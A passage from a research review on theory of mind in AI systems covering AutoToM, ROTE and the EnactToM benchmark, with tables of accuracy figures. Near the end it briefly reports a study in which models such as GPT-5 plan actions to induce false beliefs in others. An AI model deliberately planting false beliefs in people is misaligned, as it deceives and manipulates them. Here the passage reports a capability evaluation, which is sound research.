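4. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds another variable or takes an earlier moment into account.

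To decide whether an addition is worthwhile, the system calculates

U = −H − α|M|,

where H measures the uncertainty of the answer, |M| is the number of mental variables and α is a small cost for each. In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. With variables only for what she observes and believes, the system gives a probability of 0.5 to her believing that the roses are fresh. This makes H equal to 0.693, and with a cost of 0.04, U is −0.733. The system then also considers her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would hardly use roses she believed to be damaged.

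AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five datasets, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it used. Shortcuts can't explain the whole difference, because accuracy also rose from 44.0% to 75.5% on a dataset that had passed the audit by Zhong and colleagues. AutoToM attributes mental states by design, because it can represent goals and beliefs as separate variables. But it depends on the language model both to propose possible minds and to estimate how someone with each mind would behave. If an agent is unlike any the language model would propose, AutoToM never tests the right hypothesis. Its formula also gives a higher score for certainty, whether or not the answer is true.

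Those tests asked questions about characters in stories and household videos. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* tests the approach on predicting agents' actions. Its system, ROTE, asks a language model for short Python programs that might produce the behavior seen so far. It then weights each program λ by how well it fits the history h of observations oᵢ and actions aᵢ:

P(λ | h) ∝ P(λ) × P(a₁ | o₁, λ) × P(a₂ | o₂, λ) × …

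Each program gives a high probability to the action it would take and divides the remainder among the others, so one wrong prediction makes the program less likely without eliminating it. The table shows the best accuracy for each method, in percent, with three fairly small language models:

| Agents and what the method predicts | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several actions ahead | 52.2 | 34.0 | 20.2 |
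| People acting out the scripts, several actions ahead | 32.9 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Language-model agents doing chores, next action | 53.7 | 33.3 | 5.0 |

AutoToM's low scores are weak evidence against inferring goals and beliefs. With two of the three language models, it scored zero on all three kinds of agent, although guessing randomly among the six actions in the first two tests would be right about 17% of the time. It probably failed to produce usable predictions with models this small.

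ROTE had no training on these agents and never received their scripts, but the kinds of agents were probably familiar. The scripts told agents to do things like patrol the walls clockwise or carry green blocks toward a corner, and the researchers note that language models' training text contains many programs for such agents. ROTE predicted some repetitive movements better than people did, but people were better at predicting agents with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In the household simulator, where agents could see only part of their surroundings, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers forced the programs into a fixed set of states. They suggest that inverse planning may work better there.

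The paper also suggests that ROTE's programs might amount to beliefs, if a belief is a disposition to act. Under the definition of attribution used here, that depends on the program. A program that separately stores where the agent last saw an object and which object the agent is looking for has the two required variables, while a program that moves left until it reaches a wall has neither.

### Acting on what a partner knows

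A language model may describe another agent's knowledge correctly and still fail to take it into account. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks in a simulated household. Agents controlled by language models have private information, can't enter every room and may send only a few messages. For example, one agent may have to tell another which cabinet to use before the other puts an object on the wrong one. After each attempt, the agents answer questions about what their partners know. A coding agent writes the tasks, and a program checks that they are solvable. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had full information, so trouble moving around or handling objects should not explain the failures.

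On the harder half of the benchmark, none of the seven language models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they answered 45% of the questions about their partners' knowledge correctly. These two figures apply different standards, since the first requires three successes and the second is an average over single attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000 if the attempts were independent. The table compares acting and answering by the same standards, in percent, averaged over the seven models:

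| Tasks and standard | Completed the task | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, average attempt | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Standard, all three attempts | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Hard, average attempt | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| Hard, all three attempts | 0.0 | 16.4 |

On the standard tasks, there was no average gap between the share of tasks completed and the share of questions answered correctly. One model, Gemini-Flash, completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The gap on the hard tasks is large, but Juneja and colleagues designed these to resemble tasks that models had failed to complete. This design lowers completion rates without making the questions harder, but it doesn't explain why the models answered more than twice as many questions correctly on the hard tasks as on the standard ones. The two sets of questions are therefore probably not equally difficult.

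The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination. Some agents repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter, or used up their messages on someone they couldn't reach. These agents may have failed to consider other minds, or they may have a more general difficulty acting on facts they already have. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes cases in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, failing to use a fact that had nothing to do with anyone's mind.

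In other tasks, some models can act on what others believe. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether language models could induce beliefs in others by planning and acting. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people about 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku never.

EnactToM gave every agent all the information in one control, which removed the need for messages. A further control would help explain the failures by keeping the partners uninformed but telling one agent exactly what each partner knows and where it can go. If that agent still sent its messages to the wrong partner, the problem would lie in planning rather than in working out what others know.
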